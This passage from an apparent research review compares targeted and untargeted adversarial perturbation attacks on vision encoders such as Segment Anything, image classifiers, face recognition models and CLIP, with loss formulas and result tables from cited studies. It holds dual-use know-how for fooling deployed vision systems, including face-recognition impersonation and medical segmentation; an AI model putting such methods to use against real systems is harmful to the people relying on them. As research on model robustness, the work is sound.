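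The proposition follows from the chain rule and does not estimate the size of the deviation. It also leaves out a second source of error, because it evaluates both gradients at the victim's intermediate features, while a real attacker has only the surrogate's features.

In the proposition, $g$ can be the gradient of any loss, so a targeted attack on the same surrogate would deviate according to the same formula, although Xia and colleagues present the deviation as a problem with maximising feature distance. The proposition explains why transfer to a fine-tuned copy is difficult, but it gives no reason to expect a target to help.

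### Adding noise instead of a target

The attacker does not know $H_i$, so Xia and colleagues simulate it with random noise. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change that the perturbation causes in the output of block $i$. Their gradient-robust loss, which the attack maximises, is

$$\Big\|\,\Delta_m+\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\varepsilon_i\,\Delta_i\,\Big\|$$

where the $\varepsilon_i$ are random Gaussian noise. Without the noise, this is the ordinary untargeted loss on the final features. With it, the earlier blocks contribute in random proportions, so the attack can rely less on the exact way in which the surrogate's blocks work together. Real fine-tuning is not random, and the derivation drops several terms, so the loss is a rough remedy whose value depends on the experiments.

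The full method also starts from a universal perturbation computed on 20,000 natural images, followed by one step that brings the picture's average features closer to the average for natural images. That step is targeted, although its target is an average rather than a particular picture.

The table shows what each part contributes. The Dice score for the medical model measures the overlap between masks, as IoU does, but gives higher values for partial overlap. For example, an IoU of 33% corresponds to a Dice score of 50%. The camouflage score measures structural similarity to the correct mask.

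| Attack | Medical: Dice, % (lower is stronger) | Shadow: error rate (higher is stronger) | Camouflage: similarity (lower is stronger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 1.43 | 0.883 |
| Plain untargeted | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 |
| With special starting point only | 37.54 | 4.72 | 0.361 |
| With gradient-robust loss only | 6.34 | 8.07 | 0.369 |
| Full method | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 |

On the medical model, the new loss alone, which uses no target, produces 97% of the full method's improvement over the plain attack. The full method's improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. In a repeat on a subset of the data with five random seeds, the Dice score was 31.35% after the plain attack (standard deviation 1.11) and 2.01% after the full method (standard deviation 0.28).

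The results are more mixed on the shadow model, where the loss alone accounts for a little under half of the improvement and the rest appears only when Xia and colleagues add the special starting point. They did not test the universal perturbation and the targeted step towards natural features separately, so the targeted step could be responsible for some of the remaining improvement. Neither the loss nor the starting point makes much difference on the camouflage model, where the plain attack already transfers.

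### Models of different sizes

SAM-B, SAM-L and SAM-H are less closely related than a model and its fine-tuned copy. They have different numbers of blocks, so no $H_i$ turns one into another, and the proposition does not strictly apply. Xia and colleagues still tested their method on all three, using 500 images from SA-1B. The table gives the victim model's mIoU in per cent.

| Surrogate | Victim | Plain untargeted | Full method |
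|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-B | SAM-L | 24.12 | 9.27 |
| SAM-B | SAM-H | 34.96 | 15.41 |
| SAM-L | SAM-B | 21.11 | 23.05 |
| SAM-L | SAM-H | 25.10 | 28.67 |
| SAM-H | SAM-B | 29.35 | 25.26 |
| SAM-H | SAM-L | 24.71 | 18.12 |

The full method closes more than half of the gap between SAM-B and SAM-H, but it makes transfer slightly worse when SAM-L is the surrogate. So a ranking of attacks on one surrogate, such as Lu and colleagues' ranking on SAM-B, may not hold on another.

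The table also doesn't show how much of the gain needs a target, because Xia and colleagues did not run the gradient-robust loss alone in this test. The attack in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (Shen, Li and Wang, 2024) helps with this question because it uses no natural features. It spreads clicks over a region of the picture and lowers the decoder's output for each click until the mask disappears. With a budget of 8/255, perturbations computed on SAM-B left an mIoU of 1.52% on SAM-B and 40.75% on SAM-H, measured against each model's own masks for the clean pictures.

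They then randomly varied the picture at each step of the attack. They split it into spatial frequencies, from broad areas of light and dark to fine texture, multiplied the strength of each by a random number between 0.9 and 1.1, and averaged the update over several such copies. This lowered the mIoU on SAM-H from 40.75% to 9.34%. On SAM-L, the mIoU under the improved attack was 4.40%. The variation helped much less when the perturbation was limited to 2/255, lowering the mIoU on SAM-H only from 46.32% to 45.01%.

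So random changes to the picture can close most of the gap between SAM-B and SAM-H without a target image. But the attack works on masks and aims at one particular output, an empty mask, so it is not a pure example of an untargeted feature attack.

The attack's success on other models was uneven. At a budget of 8/255, it left a score of 2.61% on the smallest version of HQ-SAM, a refinement of SAM, but 57.01% on MobileSAM, a lightweight version, and 55.38% on the larger of two FastSAM models. One version of EfficientSAM scored between 11% and 12% at every budget from 2/255 to 16/255, so its score may have little to do with the perturbation.

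### Untargeted attacks with a hidden target

Targeted and untargeted attacks can overlap. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its attack as maximising the distance from the original features, but the attack starts with a pull towards natural images.

The attack searches for a whole region of effective perturbed pictures instead of a single one. Such a region is more likely to overlap with the set of pictures that fool the victim. Qin and colleagues build it from simplices, which generalise triangles and tetrahedra. A simplex with corners $x_0,\dots,x_{M-1}$ contains every weighted average

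$$\sum_{m}\omega_m x_m,\qquad \omega_m\ge0,\quad \sum_m\omega_m=1$$

The attack builds a simplicial complex, which is a collection of simplices, from four simplices with four corners each. It adds the corners one at a time. Each new corner must keep the feature distance large for random points inside the simplex, and from the third corner on, the objective also rewards volume. The final image is a random point from the complex.

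The first corner comes from a different objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_1-\|f(x+\delta)-\bar f\|_1$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average of the features of 40 pictures from SA-1B. The first term is an untargeted attack and the second is a targeted one. Adding the second term raised the error rate on the shadow model from 6.258 to 13.228. The complete attack also did better than Xia and colleagues' method on the other victim models. For a model that extracts roads from satellite pictures, the complete attack cut the share of roads found from 67.9% to 20.0%, while Xia and colleagues' method cut it to 23.0% and a plain momentum attack cut it to 34.1%.

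Among the results on models related to SAM, the doubling on the shadow model is the most favourable to Lu and colleagues, because steering by natural images made an untargeted attack transfer much better. Qin and colleagues' explanation is also close to the manifold explanation. They argue that the surrogate's gradients are unreliable on images unlike SAM's training data, and that the steering brings the images closer to that data.

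But the average of 40 feature grids may not be the features of any possible photograph, just as the average of two photographs is a double exposure. Qin and colleagues did not test an artificial feature vector at a similar distance, so the benefit might come from having a fixed target of any kind. The pull also applies only to the first corner, and the later ones follow the untargeted objective.

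### SAM 2 and SAM 3

Work on the later models includes a few comparisons between targeted and untargeted attacks, but the attacks compared also differ in other ways. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou and colleagues turned older attacks into universal ones and ran them on the smallest SAM 2 model. With click prompts, Lu and colleagues' targeted deformation attack lowered the average mIoU on three sets of videos to 52.2%, and UAPGD, an untargeted attack first developed for classifiers, lowered it to 49.0%. With box prompts, the deformation attack was the stronger of the two, at 52.2% against 61.4% for UAPGD. The attacks were made and tested on the same model, so neither result measures transfer between models.

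Zhou and colleagues' own attack, UAP-SAM2, did better than both on these videos. It pushes a frame's features away from those of the clean frame and, in the same loss term, pulls them towards those of frames from other videos. Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026), in *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, use a similar pull to attack SAM 2's object tracking in video. Their attack looks for other things in the scene that the model might confuse with the tracked object, then moves the object's features towards theirs. They classify it as primarily untargeted because the attacker doesn't pick a particular wrong object in advance, and report that it transfers to other sizes and variants of SAM 2. Both attacks use the features of real scenes to guide the perturbation, so neither is good evidence that an attack can work without them.

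Two studies report conflicting results for UAP-SAM2, an older attack, on SAM 3. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, found it second only to their new attack. It left an average mIoU of 11.58% on still images, and the deformation attack did worse. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, found UAP-SAM2 nearly useless. It lowered SAM 3's average precision, a score for finding the right objects with accurate masks, only from 59.43 to 56.82.

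The first study used a perturbation budget of 10/255 and 15 passes over 1,500 video frames, while the second used 8/255 and one pass over 100 pictures. These choices can evidently matter more than whether the attack has a target. In the second study, Xia and colleagues' method was the best of the older attacks and left a score of 21.76. The attack from *Robust SAM* (2025), which disrupts features that matter for both clicks and boxes, left a score of 47.54.

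Wang and colleagues provide the clearest case of transfer in the newer models. Their universal perturbation uses no target image. It pushes SAM 3's image features away from their original values, lowers the model's confidence that the requested object is present, and damages the masks. Removing the feature term from the objective weakened the attack more than removing any other term. The perturbation was computed on SAM 3, where it lowered average precision from 59.43 to 18.73, a fall of 68%. The relative fall was slightly larger on the closely related SAM 3.1, where average precision dropped from 45.75 to 13.66, or 70%.

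### Consequences for the manifold claim

Untargeted attacks can transfer within the SAM family without a natural target. The camouflage result is consistent with the manifold explanation, which predicts poor transfer only where encoders disagree off the manifold. A fine-tuned copy keeps most of the original's behaviour, including its responses to patterns that no photograph contains. The result fits the sensitivity explanation equally well, as in the worked example where surrogate and victim have the same gains.

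The medical model is a harder case for the manifold explanation. The untargeted attack did lose much of its effect there, the pattern that led Lu and colleagues to their conclusion, but adding noise to the loss restored most of it. The attack may have relied too much on the surrogate's peculiarities, so a large gap between surrogate and victim is not evidence that the attack needs natural images to guide it. The noise might instead work by suppressing the off-manifold part of the perturbation, which would fit the manifold explanation, but Xia and colleagues did not measure this.

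Universal perturbations raise a further difficulty because they add one fixed pattern to every picture, while the on-manifold directions differ between pictures. Turning a cup, for example, changes different pixels from opening a door. A few changes, such as a slight shift in brightness, are natural in almost any photograph, but a fixed pattern is unlikely to point mainly along the manifold for every picture. If Wang and colleagues' pattern is mostly off-manifold, its undiminished effect on SAM 3.1 shows that off-manifold perturbations can transfer very well between closely related models.

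Qin and colleagues' result is consistent with the possibility that natural features could still help when the victim model is less similar to the surrogate. Testing this would require applying the same noise or frequency changes in a targeted and an untargeted attack, then checking whether the target still improves transfer.

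## Targeted and untargeted feature attacks on image classifiers and face recognition models

Researchers working on image classifiers have long found that untargeted attacks transfer readily and targeted ones barely at all, the opposite of Lu and colleagues' view. The two views need not conflict, because work on classifiers usually measures how often a targeted attack produces the chosen output, while Lu and colleagues measured how much attacks damaged masks. A fairer comparison would use the error that each kind of attack causes, which few studies of classifiers report.

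### Why targeted attacks seemed not to transfer

In 2017, Google Brain organised a competition with separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 unpublished photographs, with a budget drawn at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16/255, and gave the results to every defence. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, give the scoring rules. For an attack $a$, a set $D$ of defences and $N$ photographs $I_k$ with true classes $y_k$ and target classes $t_k$, the untargeted and targeted scores were

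$$\frac{1}{|D|N}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k))\ne y_k\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{|D|N}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k,t_k))=t_k\big]$$

A bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Each photograph belonged to one of 1,000 classes, so an attack that made a defence output a random wrong label would score 1 point in the untargeted track but only about 0.001 points on average in the targeted one.

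A team from Tsinghua University won both attack tracks with versions of the same momentum method, scoring 0.78 in the untargeted track and 0.40 in the targeted one. The 0.40 overstates transfer, because the team had seen none in its own targeted tests and so aimed its entry at a few popular public models, which many of the defences used. An attack's worst-case score is its result against the defence that resisted it best. The highest worst-case score among untargeted attacks was 0.34, while every targeted attack scored zero.

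Targeted attacks had failed to transfer partly because of how they were optimised. In *CAAD 2018*, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) describe how they won both attack tracks of the 2018 competition, which allowed a perturbation budget of 32/255. They first ran the 2017 winner's targeted attack for 1,000 steps. Inception-v3, one of the attack's surrogates, output the target class for every picture, but NASNet, which was not a surrogate, did so for only 0.52%. When they randomly resized and padded the picture at each step, target success on NASNet rose to 42.5% after 100 steps and 71.5% after 1,000. With only 10 steps, blurring the gradient so that neighbouring pixels change together raised it from 0.12% to 29.6%.

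The target classes and surrogate models were the same throughout. A fixed target therefore did little to improve transfer until the attack was prevented from exploiting quirks specific to the surrogate models. Random changes to the image had a similar effect on the untargeted attack that Shen and colleagues ran on Segment Anything models.

### Targeted transfer in 2026

Targeted attacks now transfer well between some ordinary classifiers. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran several techniques both with and without a target class, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The table gives their results, in per cent, averaged over the seven undefended victim models.

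| Technique | Error, untargeted attack | Target success, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| L2T (learned combinations of image changes) | 85.5 | 77.6 |
| BSR (shuffled and rotated blocks) | 84.5 | 27.0 |
| DeCoWA (warped images) | 81.8 | 25.9 |
| OPS (random image operations and noise) | 96.5 | 23.7 |

The error an attack causes is a poor predictor of how well it will reach a chosen class. Of the four attacks, OPS causes the most error but has the lowest target success, while L2T and BSR differ by 50 points in target success despite causing almost the same error.

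L2T also provides a rare case where targeted and untargeted results can be compared. On Visformer, a vision transformer, the targeted version of L2T reached the target class for 93.6% of pictures. The target class is never the correct one, so the error rate was at least 93.6%, compared with 88.0% for the untargeted version. Using a target may have helped, but the targeted attack also ran for 300 steps and the untargeted one for 10.

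Most targeted attacks still fail against four of the benchmark's five defences. The fifth, HGD, which tries to remove the perturbation before classification, is much weaker, and L2T reached the target for 86.8% of pictures against it. Against an adversarially trained model, L2T reached the target for only 0.2% of pictures, while its untargeted version caused an error rate of 48.6%. Much of that error probably isn't due to the attack, since the model's error rate was about 40% even under the weakest attacks in the benchmark.

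*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reports how often AA makes a model predict the target class when the attack is transferred between VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50. With ten target classes and a budget of 16/255, AA succeeded on between 0% and 2% of images, although the same attack beat both untargeted attacks in Lu and colleagues' test on SAM. Pulling an image's features towards those of another image can evidently disturb a model without making it recognise what the other image shows.

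### A pull and a push in the same attack

The best evidence on classifiers about pushing and pulling features comes from Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*. Their attack replaces AA's single target picture with a whole class. For a layer $l$ of the surrogate and a class $c$, they train a small network to estimate $p(c\mid f_l(x))$, the probability that the features at that layer come from a picture of class $c$. The attack then looks for a perturbation that makes this probability high for the target class $t$. A second version adds a push away from the original features:

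$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;p\big(t\mid f_l(x+\delta)\big)+\eta\,\frac{\|f_l(x+\delta)-f_l(x)\|_2}{\|f_l(x)\|_2}$$

The last term is the ordinary untargeted feature attack divided by a constant. A third version instead lowers the estimated probability of the image's original class.

In their largest test, Inkawhich and colleagues gave each picture a random target from all 1,000 ImageNet classes and used a perturbation budget of 16/255. They counted only pictures that both the surrogate and the victim classified correctly before the attack. The table gives error and target success rates as percentages.

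| Attack | DenseNet-121 to VGG19: error | DenseNet-121 to VGG19: target success | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121: error | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121: target success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack on the class scores | 48.6 | 1.4 | 44.3 | 2.9 |
| Pull only | 64.9 | 15.5 | 56.4 | 12.6 |
| Pull, and push away from the original class | 91.9 | 21.7 | 87.3 | 15.9 |
| Pull, and push away from the original features | 81.2 | 29.0 | 82.6 | 24.3 |

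Pushing the features away from where they started raised both error and target success for all four pairs of models tested. If the push only added noise that doesn't affect other networks, as Lu and colleagues suggest it does for SAM, it should not have made the victim model more likely to predict the target class.

The size of this effect is surprising because the weight $\eta$ was only one millionth. A likely explanation is that the attack rescales its gradient at every step and then uses only the signs. While the features are far from the target class, the pull determines the direction. Once the estimated probability is almost 1, the pull's gradient nearly vanishes, and even a tiny push can determine the direction instead. The attack may therefore pull first and then push, although Inkawhich and colleagues do not test this.

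They also ran three untargeted attacks with VGG19 as the victim. One lowers the estimated probability of the original class, one only pushes the features away from their original values, and one does both. The combined attack worked best overall. Using the best layer, and averaged over DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 as surrogates, it caused 37% error at a budget of 4/255 and 79% at 8/255, compared with 28% and 52% for the best attack on the class scores.

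With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the plain push did slightly better than the combination, but it was less consistent with ResNet-50. The push uses no label, class probability or target, so it is the kind of attack that Lu and colleagues expect to fail on SAM. Lowering the class probability alone often did worse than the momentum attack, so the push seems to have been the more useful part of the combination.

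The targeted and untargeted scores are not directly comparable because the untargeted attacks had a half or a quarter of the budget and the two tests used different selections of pictures. Still, the larger budget favours the targeted attacks, and the pull alone caused only 64.9% error on VGG19 from DenseNet-121 and 54.6% from ResNet-50. The best untargeted attack exceeded both figures at half the budget. A larger budget should not weaken that attack, since the attacker need not use all of it. On these classifiers, then, a target does not seem to help an attack cause errors, which is what the class-structure explanation predicts.

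This comparison omits AA. Inkawhich and colleagues report that AA usually caused more errors than the pull alone, but they show its error rates only as curves. They also never ran AA and the plain push at the same budget, which would have been the closest equivalent to Lu and colleagues' experiment.

These results suggest that a study comparing the two attacks could use a single surrogate layer for both. The best layer for targeted attacks was in the middle of the network, was about the same for every victim, and also worked well without a target. Perturbations computed on early layers caused many errors but seldom produced the target class, so a study that used an early layer would make targeted attacks look strong if it measured errors and very weak if it measured target success.

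### Untargeted feature attacks on other architectures

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, TAP caused more than 93% error on both VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, while an attack on the loss alone, with momentum, caused 57.9% and 53.4%. This makes it less likely that TAP works on classifiers only because of its loss term. Its other terms, which push the features away and smooth the perturbation, account for much of its success on these two models.

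On ViT, however, TAP caused 15.2% error and the loss-only attack 14.5%. ViT learned the same 1,000 classes as the other victims, so if the class-structure explanation were right, pushing away from the original features should have worked there too. The sensitivity explanation fits this result better, because ResNet-50, VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 are all convolutional networks and probably respond strongly to many of the same patterns, while a transformer processes images differently.

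An untargeted feature attack can still transfer to ViT if it is selective about which features it disturbs. BFA, another attack in the benchmark, weights the surrogate's features to try to avoid disturbing those that only the surrogate uses. It caused 52.7% error on ViT without a target image. This again suggests that the difficulty in transferring comes from features specific to the surrogate, and that using a target image is only one possible way to avoid them.

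Wang and colleagues also tested BFA and ILPD with a target class. Average target success was only 4.3% for BFA and 1.6% for ILPD. But even on ResNet-50, the surrogate, BFA reached the target for only 24.8% of pictures and ILPD for 14.2%. Because both attacks mostly failed on their own surrogate, their low scores on victim models are not evidence of poor transfer.

Wang and colleagues conclude from their targeted results that changing a network's intermediate features works better than changing its final class scores. That conclusion depends heavily on one method, Clean Feature Mixup, which had an average target success of 37.7%. During the attack, it randomly mixes features from other, unperturbed images into those of the perturbed image, so the target's features have to persist despite the added ones. PATA+ does something similar with pixels. FFT, which also works on intermediate features,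 averaged 13.3%, slightly below the 14.8% of a simple attack on the target's class score.

### What the surrogate has learned

The choice of surrogate model can matter more than the method of attack. Springer and colleagues' feature-matching experiment showed that a natural target is not enough for good transfer. They also tested attacks that aim at a class, using ResNet-50 surrogates trained to resist perturbations up to a certain Euclidean length, called the robustness parameter. The table gives the target success rate, in per cent, for an attack that raises the score of the target class.

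| Victim | Standard surrogate | Robustness parameter 0.1 | Robustness parameter 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |

A robustness parameter of 0.1 is tiny, since the attack's budget of 16/255 allows a perturbation more than 200 times as long on a 224 by 224 pixel image. Yet this slight robustness training almost doubled target success on VGG16 and raised it more than eightfold on ViT. The gain was smallest on DenseNet-121, where the standard surrogate already did well.

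Slightly robust surrogates also raised the error rate on every convolutional victim, so the improvement extends beyond reaching a target. We would expect this if the training removes sensitivities that other models lack.

The same study shows that a victim model can output the target class even when its features for the attacked image don't resemble those of a target image. EfficientNet-B4 assigned the target class to 39.6% of the adversarial images made with the standard surrogate. When the attack instead moved the surrogate's features for an image towards those of a particular photograph, the two images' features in EfficientNet-B4 had an average cosine similarity of only 0.085. Springer and colleagues suggest that attacks from standard networks exploit a few vulnerable features that models share, while slightly robust networks share many more features with other models.

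These similarities are hard to interpret because Springer and colleagues do not give the values for unperturbed pictures. On CLIP, the similarity was 0.529 with the standard surrogate and at most 0.613 with a robust one, which they describe as high. But the class attack from the standard surrogate reached its target on CLIP for only 0.4% of pictures, so much of the 0.529 may be similarity that CLIP gives almost any two pictures.

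Feature transfer between standard networks is not always poor, either. On CIFAR-10, the similarity on VGG16 was 0.736 with a standard surrogate and rose only to 0.749 with the best robust one. The convolutional victims in that test had started from networks trained on ImageNet and had only ten classes to learn, so the features of different networks may have had less room to differ.

Naseer and colleagues tested whether the surrogate needs to have learned classes at all. They train a separate network, the generator, to add perturbations that lead to one target class. Its training uses 50,000 ordinary pictures and 1,300 photographs of the target class. A fixed surrogate computes features for both sets, and the generator learns to make the features of the perturbed pictures resemble those of the target photographs. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two sets of features, converted into probabilities, the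 main part of the loss is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Further terms require the effect to survive rotation, cropping and colour changes, and match how similar the pictures in each set are to one another.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, the generator reached the target for 78.2% of pictures on VGG-19 and 81.6% on DenseNet-121. CDA, an earlier generator that learns from class scores, reached the target for 64.6% and 73.6%. A momentum attack computed separately for each picture reached it for only 1.6% and 3.4%.

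Naseer and colleagues then replaced the surrogate with MoCo, an encoder trained on images without labels. The perturbations still made ordinary classifiers output the target class, and they succeeded more often than perturbations from the two earlier generators, which had used a classifier trained on labels. So a surrogate's features can guide an attack on a classifier even if the surrogate was not trained on class labels.

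That weakens one reading of the class-structure explanation, in which models trained with and without labels respond to different things. It does not test the explanation's main prediction, because there was no untargeted generator for comparison. Choosing 1,300 photographs of the same kind of object also introduced class information, and an encoder such as MoCo may separate many classes without being trained on labels.

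The generator experiments also raise a problem for the manifold explanation. When the target was "snowmobile", a generator trained against DenseNet-121 emphasised the vehicle's blades, while one trained against the closely related DenseNet-169 emphasised the pine trees in the background. Both patterns come from natural photographs of snowmobiles, but the two networks rely on them to different degrees, so natural content can also be specific to a surrogate. Training against four DenseNets at once raised target success on ResNet-50 from 68.7% to 88.8%, presumably because the generator had to find content that all four use.

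Inkawhich and colleagues found a link between how clearly a surrogate separates classes and how well targeted attacks transfer from it. They measured how many small steps it takes to move a picture's features into the region of another class, compared with its own. By this measure, VGG19 separated the classes much less clearly than DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50. It was also the worst surrogate, with an average target success of 2.3% in a ten-class test, compared with 34% for DenseNet-121 and 18% for ResNet-50. Clear class regions may give a targeted attack a better direction to follow, but with only three networks, other differences between them could explain the result.

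### Impersonation and dodging in face recognition

Face recognition offers a nearly matched pair of attacks. The encoder turns a photograph of a face into a feature vector, and the system accepts two photographs as the same person if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. In a dodging attack, the attacker alters a photograph $x$ so that it no longer matches a stored photograph $r$ of the same person. In an impersonation attack, the altered photograph has to match a photograph $t$ of someone else:

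$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(r)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(t)\big)$$

Targeted and untargeted attacks can use the same encoder, layer, distance and number of steps. Face encoders usually learn from photographs labelled by person, so the class-structure explanation predicts that dodging (untargeted) will transfer about as well as impersonation (targeted).

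Unlike TAP, dodging normally has a nonzero gradient at the start, because $r$ is a different photograph from $x$. The attack therefore has a fixed direction to follow, away from $f(r)$. By the derivation of the sensitivity explanation, dodging should then depend less on the surrogate's most sensitive pattern than an attack that starts from noise, so this explanation also predicts a fairly small difference between dodging and impersonation. The manifold explanation predicts an advantage for impersonation, because only impersonation pulls towards the features of a real photograph.

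Success rates alone would not show which kind of attack transfers better. A classifier outputs a single label, so a successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, but a face recognition model can match one photograph to two people. Suppose the features of the attacker's stored photograph are (1, 0, 0), those of the other person's are (0, 1, 0), and the threshold is 0.4. An altered photograph with features (0.6, 0.6, 0.53) has a similarity of about 0.6 to both, so the impersonation succeeds even though the system still recognises the attacker. The two attacks also start at different distances from the threshold, depending on how alike two photographs of the same person usually are.

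A useful study would therefore report how far each attack moves the similarity on both the surrogate and the victim, and how often it crosses the threshold. The short overview of face recognition in Wang and colleagues' survey covers other ways to improve transfer, such as adding varied make-up or perturbing regions of the face that matter little for identity, but gives no scores for impersonation or dodging.

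## Tests on CLIP, DINOv2 and vision-language models

CLIP and DINOv2, like SAM's encoder, learn without a fixed list of classes, so attacks on them can test whether Lu and colleagues' result holds outside the SAM family. If it does, an untargeted attack on one of these encoders should do little to another. In studies of these encoders, some untargeted attacks transfer well and others hardly at all, depending largely on the surrogate and the size of the perturbation. None of these studies compares targeted and untargeted feature attacks under the same conditions, so they can't show whether adding a target improves transfer.

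### Untargeted attacks across training methods

A system that uses a general-purpose encoder for a narrow task needs a detector that rejects pictures outside the task. *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley, 2023) introduces an attack that tries to make such a detector reject pictures it should accept. The attack, Away From Start, is the plain untargeted feature attack with cosine similarity as the measure. It ran for 20 steps with momentum and random resizing, under a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice that of the SAM study.

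The first tests were on CLIP models, which classified each picture by comparing its features with those of captions such as "this is a photo of a beagle". The table gives their percentage accuracy on the perturbed pictures, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The pictures show either pet breeds or the 20 classes of ImageNet-20. OpenAI released some of the models, and LAION, an open-data group, released the others.

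| Surrogate | Pets: surrogate | Pets: other CLIP models | ImageNet-20: surrogate | ImageNet-20: other CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 1.7 | 49.9 | 1.6 | 63.3 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 7.0 | 57.6 | 8.2 | 69.6 |
| LAION ViT-B/32 | 1.0 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 53.4 |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 2.7 | 39.8 |
| Both LAION models above | – | 7.9 | – | 25.8 |
| Both LAION models and DINOv2 | – | 4.0 | – | 20.5 |

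The untargeted attack left the other models with 16.4% accuracy on pets when it used the best single surrogate and 57.6% when it used the worst. Part of this difference may come from the choice of victims. Five of the eight CLIP models came from LAION, so a LAION surrogate had four victims from its own family and an OpenAI surrogate had only two.

Adding DINOv2 to the surrogates made the attack stronger against CLIP models, although DINOv2 was trained without captions. A perturbation that has to disturb both kinds of encoder is less able to rely on the peculiarities of either.

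Inkawhich and colleagues then tested the attacks on victim models from other families. DINOv2 was trained on images alone, and SWAG on weakly labelled images. A simple classifier on top of each unchanged encoder identified the pet breed.

| Surrogate | Accuracy of DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Accuracy of SWAG ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP models | 38.1 | 11.0 |
| Smaller DINOv2 | 3.2 | 14.7 |
| Smaller SWAG | 70.3 | 10.6 |
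| Two CLIP models and smaller DINOv2 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Two CLIP models and smaller SWAG | 30.6 | 4.8 |

Untargeted attacks made on the smaller DINOv2 reduced the larger one's accuracy to near chance. Neither model was trained on labels or captions, so untargeted attacks can transfer between encoders trained without them. This counts against the class-structure explanation but doesn't refute it, because DINOv2's features separate pet breeds well enough for a simple classifier to use them. In this respect, they may be more like a classifier's features than like SAM's.

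Transfer was also lopsided. Perturbations from DINOv2 left SWAG with 14.7% accuracy, while those from SWAG left DINOv2 with 70.3%. The similarity of two encoders is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference on its own, but the sensitivity explanation can. Suppose one pixel pattern moves the features of encoders A and B by 5 each, and another moves A's by 1 and B's by 6. An untargeted attack on A uses the first pattern, which moves A's features more, and so moves B's by 5. An attack on B uses the second and moves A's by only 1. Every surrogate reduced SWAG's accuracy to below 15%, so SWAG may also simply be fragile.

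The larger budget is probably not the main reason for the contrast with SAM. On the pets task, Inkawhich and colleagues report that the attack still severely degraded two unseen CLIP models at 8/255, while random noise at 16/255 had very little effect. The victim with a different architecture, a convolutional network, needed a larger perturbation than the vision transformer.

### Where the perturbed features end up

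Inkawhich and colleagues used t-SNE, which plots points so that neighbours stay close together, to see what the attack does to features. The surrogate was LAION's ViT-H/14 and the victim was OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The perturbed pictures were still mixed in with the clean ones at 4/255, but they formed a separate cluster at 8/255 in the surrogate and at 16/255 in the victim.

In Lu and colleagues' histograms, the untargeted attack seemed to have no more effect on the victim model than noise. The untargeted attack on OpenAI's CLIP model did have an effect, even though no natural image had guided it.

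The separate cluster on the map doesn't establish that the perturbations transferred despite leaving the image manifold. The perturbed pictures were almost indistinguishable from natural photographs outside the 20 classes, such as those of textures, plants and places. Their features had therefore left the region of the task's classes, but not necessarily the region of natural images. A map of features also doesn't directly show the perturbation's direction in pixel space. But if only on-manifold directions transferred, this attack would have had to find one without a natural target to guide it.

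### A targeted attack that starts from noise

Inkawhich and colleagues also built a targeted attack, with a caption as the target instead of a picture. It starts from an image $x$ of pure random noise and solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,q(y)\big)-0.25\,\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)$$

where $q(y)$ is CLIP's feature vector for a caption that names the class $y$. The second term is the untargeted attack again, included because earlier work had found that it helps transfer.

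They computed 1,000 such images for each task on two LAION models and tested them on OpenAI's ViT-L/14. This model assigned the intended class to 77.8% of the pets images and 94.0% of the ImageNet-20 images. Its detector accepted 69.4% and 82.6% of them, respectively, as belonging to the task, at a threshold that accepts 95% of genuine photographs.

The finished images contain some structure but do not look like photographs. An image far from the manifold can therefore contain what a second CLIP model recognises as a particular breed of dog. Although neither the starting image nor the target was a picture of anything, the perturbation could still include natural shapes, since it has to produce features that match the name of a real object.

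These rates are not comparable with the untargeted results because the targeted attack ran for 500 steps instead of 20, started from noise instead of photographs, and included its own push. Inkawhich and colleagues left a version that starts from photographs to future work.

### Weak transfer with smaller perturbations

Pulfer and colleagues ran an untargeted attack with almost the same objective on 18 encoders and found much less transfer. They trained a classifier and a segmentation model on each encoder, then compared the damage with that of an attack designed for the victim and its task:

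$$\eta = 100\times\frac{\text{score after the feature attack}-\text{clean score}}{\text{score after the task's own attack}-\text{clean score}}$$

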